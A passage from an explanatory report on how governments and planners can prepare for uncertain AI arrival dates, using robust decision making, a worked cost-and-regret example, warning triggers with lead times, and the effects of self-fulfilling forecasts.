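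The cause of a slowdown affects how it could end. If researchers have run out of ideas, someone has to find a new one, and nobody knows how long that will take. If companies have chosen to stop, they can restart whenever they choose, as OpenAI did after its short pause in September 2026. If chipmakers keep producing chips during a longer pause, progress could then resume faster than before. A deliberate slowdown can also apply to only one country, leaving another free to catch up.

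The British set leaves out capable AI that spreads slowly for a different reason. The office generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption, though it admits this may be wrong. On its scale from 1 to 5, the two slow scenarios both score 1 for AI's abilities, and they score 1 and 3 for adoption. The other three score at least 3 for abilities and at least 4 for adoption. None of the five describes the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI is very capable but users are cautious or reluctant.

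Hobbs and colleagues mention this combination in only one sentence of each of their two faster scenarios, noting that public acceptance could decline as the technology improves. Yet of the missing cases, it is the closest to 2026, when AI contributed to mathematical proofs while most British firms didn't use it.

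## How can a plan hold up if the date is wrong by decades?

A plan can survive a badly wrong date if its first steps are useful whenever AI arrives and its expensive steps begin only after events that people can observe. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares the problem to governing a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if the town does nothing else and the volcano stays quiet, it will have wasted years when it could have built the earthworks.

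Ord worries that when ministers hear experts don't know the date, they will feel free to assume whichever credible date suits them. He also argues against waiting for certainty, because he expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be left.

### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 book for RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a formal method for planning under "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the system works, how likely each outcome is or how good or bad it would be. AI timelines fit this description because forecasters disagree about whether AI can take over its own research, and they give very different probabilities for the same year.

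In a conventional analysis, analysts first settle the probabilities and then pick the plan with the best average result. In robust decision making, they start with the plans. They list the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success and how these might be related. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds to millions of possible futures. The analysts look for futures in which a plan fails, change the plan and run it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

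Lempert and his colleagues tried the method on sustainable development over the 21st century. They rejected several strategies before finding one that did well under four different sets of values. This strategy sets environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to reach them, within limits on cost. RAND experts standing in for the public then invented surprises, and the team tested the strategy against them. It still failed in a few futures, and the team said decision-makers who adopted it would be betting that those futures wouldn't happen. The exercise was a demonstration and had too little detail to support real policy advice.

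For AI, the arrival date would be one uncertainty among many. The published scenario sets contain only four or five futures each, so a plan could succeed in all of them and fail in one that the writers left out. Simulating a million futures helps only if the model includes the factors that turn out to matter. For example, a model that varies the growth of computing power won't produce a public backlash unless someone has included that possibility.

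### A worked example

Suppose a government has to prepare for AI that could replace most office workers, and "early" means by the end of 2032. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

Preparing costs the government 20 whether it acts now or later. If the government prepares fully now and AI comes late, it has to redo some of the work, which costs another 15. If it waits and AI comes early, it has to prepare in a hurry and the country suffers 80 in damage. It can also prepare in stages, doing the first part now and the rest when it sees certain warning signs. Staging reduces the damage from early arrival to 31 and the cost of redoing work after late arrival to 6.

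| Plan | Cost if AI is early | Cost if AI is late | Average cost at a 30% chance of early arrival | Average cost at a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation now | 20 | 35 | 30.5 | 32.8 |
| Staged preparation | 51 | 26 | 33.5 | 29.8 |
| Waiting | 100 | 20 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the average costs are:

- full preparation: 20*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 35 − 15*p*
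- staged preparation: 51*p* + 26(1 − *p*) = 26 + 25*p*
- waiting: 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*

Waiting and staging cost the same when 55*p* = 6, or *p* ≈ 11%. Staging and full preparation cost the same when 40*p* = 9, or *p* = 22.5%. Waiting is therefore cheapest below 11%, staging between 11% and 22.5%, and full preparation above that. A government that lowers its estimate of the probability of early arrival from 30% to 15% should switch from full preparation to staging, but not to waiting.

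The median date doesn't appear in this calculation. In the earlier example of a two-peaked forecast, one disappointing model moved the forecaster's median from 2031 to 2045, but her estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2032 fell only from 60% to 43%. With these costs, she should prepare fully at either probability. A second forecaster whose estimate fell from 25% to 20% should change plans, even though her median might hardly move. The choice matters less for the second forecaster, because at 20% the two plans differ in average cost by only 1.

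People who can't agree on any probability could compare the plans by regret, which is the extra cost of a plan over the one that would have been best. Full preparation has a regret of 0 if AI is early and 15 if it is late. Staging has regrets of 31 and 6, and waiting has 80 and 0. If people pick the plan with the smallest maximum regret, they would choose full preparation, at 15. But they would choose it even if early arrival had only a 1% chance, when full preparation would cost about 14 more than waiting on average.

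Better warning signs could change the answer more than a better forecast could. If they let the government finish preparing sooner, so that staging costs 34 instead of 51 when AI is early, then staging is the cheapest plan for any probability of early AI between about 8% and 39%. Its maximum regret also falls to 14, the lowest of the three plans.

### The costs of preparing too late and too early

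Sarma and colleagues argue in a RAND report that if AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it comes in 2050, they say, a country that prepared in the 2020s will still have gained skilled staff and better ways to test AI. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction. The team checked the facts, but the report's claims about other people's work are still worth checking against the originals.

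Others argue for acting quickly. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025) called for a technical report to the European Council, ideally within six months, because AGI may be near. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should focus on early arrival because, in their experience, work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but the reverse is less often true.

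Preparing too early can damage credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject when 2027 passes uneventfully, because so many heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. By 2035, those who warned about AI may have lost much of their influence. Another reader thought the scenario should have used a more cautious year, and someone else replied that a public figure could reasonably warn of a serious risk that is less than 50% likely. To allow for both concerns, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

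Rules can also become outdated or do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation could favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct openly available models and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on chip exports to China. If AI arrives in 2035, the restrictions will have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and may have helped it get ahead.

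Investors who build too early can be left with equipment that nobody needs yet. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, as it has historically, a company that buys chips five years too soon gets only about a quarter of the computing power it could have bought with the same money by waiting.

The argument that early preparation is cheap insurance is strong for trained staff and testing methods, but much weaker for a trillion dollars of chips. As Sarma and colleagues point out, people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

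### Which decisions depend most on the date?

Most fields include some decisions that make sense whenever AI arrives and others that depend heavily on the date.

| Field | Useful whenever AI arrives | Depends heavily on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Better ways to test AI systems | Fixes for today's models, and projects that take ten years |
| Regulation | Expert staff, and access to models before release | Detailed limits written for current models |
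| Power and chips | Grid connections that other industries could use | Large orders of chips |
| Education | Reading, mathematics and the ability to learn new skills | Courses built around one AI tool or one occupation |
| Careers | Skills that many employers want | Projects that take five years or more to pay off |

Sarma and colleagues think governments should fund research and training steadily, because stopping and restarting with each new forecast is expensive. They would base security measures on what a model can do before it is released, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists.

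Most help for workers can wait until wages or employment change. But a government needs years to pass laws and set up benefits and retraining programmes, so it has to do this before it knows whether workers will need the help. Even with these programmes in place, the help might not be enough if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once.

In education, the length of the commitment matters most. A retraining course lasts months, so its organisers can plan it around jobs that already exist. A child who starts school in 2027 will leave in about 2040, so no school can base that child's education on a single forecast.

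Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks from AI, because a book takes about five years to have much effect, but he now thinks he overrated this argument. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. The commenter who favours early-arrival work gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, so the book would keep about half. Even then, it could still be worth writing if it would do ten times as much good as a quicker project.

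He also thinks people are too afraid of feeling foolish if AI makes years of their work obsolete. Feeling foolish later doesn't mean they made a bad choice at the time. No one needs to prepare for every date, as long as someone is working on each plausible one.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing early and late arrival by both their probability and how much difference one's work could make in each case. For example, if early arrival has a 25% chance and late arrival 75%, but a person's work would matter three times as much in the early case, the two deserve equal weight (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). Forethought disputes the common assumption that work always matters more if AI comes early, but presents the note as a rough first attempt.

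### How to write a trigger

A trigger is an observable event that planners agree in advance to respond to. Sarma and colleagues say, for example, that people should reconsider a plan based on late arrival if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both events may already have happened, depending on the definition. Redwood Research estimates that in March 2026 AI could already do month-long software projects that were easy to check, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether this is true more generally. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company judged that in August Claude led only about a quarter of its research and development.

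Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and reached huge numbers of users without any single milestone causing a dramatic policy change. People also argue about what a milestone means once it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

This is compatible with their advice to set triggers if a trigger starts a review instead of putting a fixed policy into effect. But a committee can review something indefinitely, so the trigger should specify who decides, by when, and what happens if they don't.

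#### Allowing enough time

Flood planners have faced a similar problem with rising seas. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) explain in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* that a warning must leave enough time to study, prepare and carry out the next step, which they call the lead time. Planners can find the latest moment to start by counting back the lead time from the point at which the current plan stops working.

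For AI, the calculation is simple if the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. If a measure has to be ready when the horizon reaches *H*, takes *L* months to set up and the horizon doubles every *D* months, work has to begin when the horizon is

*H* / 2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose a government wants a new unemployment benefit in place before AI can complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) half the time, and needs 18 months to set it up. If the time horizon, meaning the length of task AI can complete half the time, doubles every four months, the government has to start when the horizon reaches about 7 hours. If it doubles every eight months, the government can wait until the horizon reaches 35 hours. METR's estimates had passed 7 hours by February 2026, so on the faster path the government is already late if it hasn't started.

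The first response to a warning can be small. When Dutch planners saw signs that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, they commissioned more research and did not change the construction schedule.

#### Choosing what to watch

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish between measuring a problem's causes and its effects. Sea level gives an earlier and clearer warning than flood damage, but damage is more likely to persuade people to act. In AI, computing power and test results are the early signs, and layoffs are among the effects. A planner who waits for layoffs will have convincing evidence but little time to respond.

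They judge an indicator by five criteria: it must be measurable and reliable, give timely warning, convince the people who have to act, and have a clear link to an institution that can act. Multiweek software projects could meet most of these criteria if someone built a suitable test, but they would still lack the link to an institution, because no labour ministry has an obvious duty to respond to a programming result.

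#### Making it work in both directions

A plan that responds only to fast progress will become steadily more expensive if AI comes late. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests designing policies that adjust themselves. Its example is a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost.

An invented pair of triggers for the government in the worked example might read:

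- **To speed up:** if two independent testers find that an AI system completes at least half of a new set of two-week software projects without help, the minister must start the second stage within 60 days or publish reasons for not doing so.
- **To slow down:** if no system has completed a quarter of such projects by the end of 2029, the temporary rules from the first stage expire unless parliament renews them. The testing staff stay.

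The gap between a half and a quarter keeps small changes in the results from switching the plan back and forth. The testers need new projects each time because AI may have seen the old ones in training.

The slow-down trigger also allows much more time, because a slowdown can continue for most of a year before it is clear in the data. The trigger should exclude deliberate pauses, because companies can resume work quickly, as OpenAI did after 11 days.

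A lower threshold for speeding up gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. With the costs in the example, a false alarm wastes at most 15, while missing early arrival altogether costs an extra 80, so the government should accept several false alarms to avoid one miss. But if there are too many, people may stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can change the date they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and skilled people, which may bring AI sooner, while pessimistic ones may do the opposite. Their example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared timetable, and each knew it would fall behind the others if it missed the schedule. According to Sarma and colleagues, Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

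AI companies now depend on lenders and investors to fund much of their growth in computing power. If enough investors came to expect AGI in 2050 instead of 2030, the companies would have less money for chips, and progress would probably slow. The later forecast would then partly cause the delay. The size of this effect is unclear, because revenue also pays for chips and doesn't depend on when anyone expects AGI.

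A warning can also prevent the predicted event. If governments restrict development because of a forecast of early and dangerous AI, AI will arrive later and the forecaster will seem to have been wrong.

Conditional forecasts help a plan hold up if the date is wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a date would change under different levels of investment or different policies. Unlike a single date, which is based on fixed assumptions about investment and policy, these forecasts also show decision-makers what their own choices might achieve.

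Triggers can also give companies a reason to change what they report. A company that expects new rules once AI does half of its research has a reason to report a lower share. Sarma and colleagues think companies may be reluctant even to develop such metrics, for fear of regulators, rivals and bad publicity. Governments would therefore do better to rely on outside reviewers with access to internal data, as METR had at Anthropic, than on companies' own figures.
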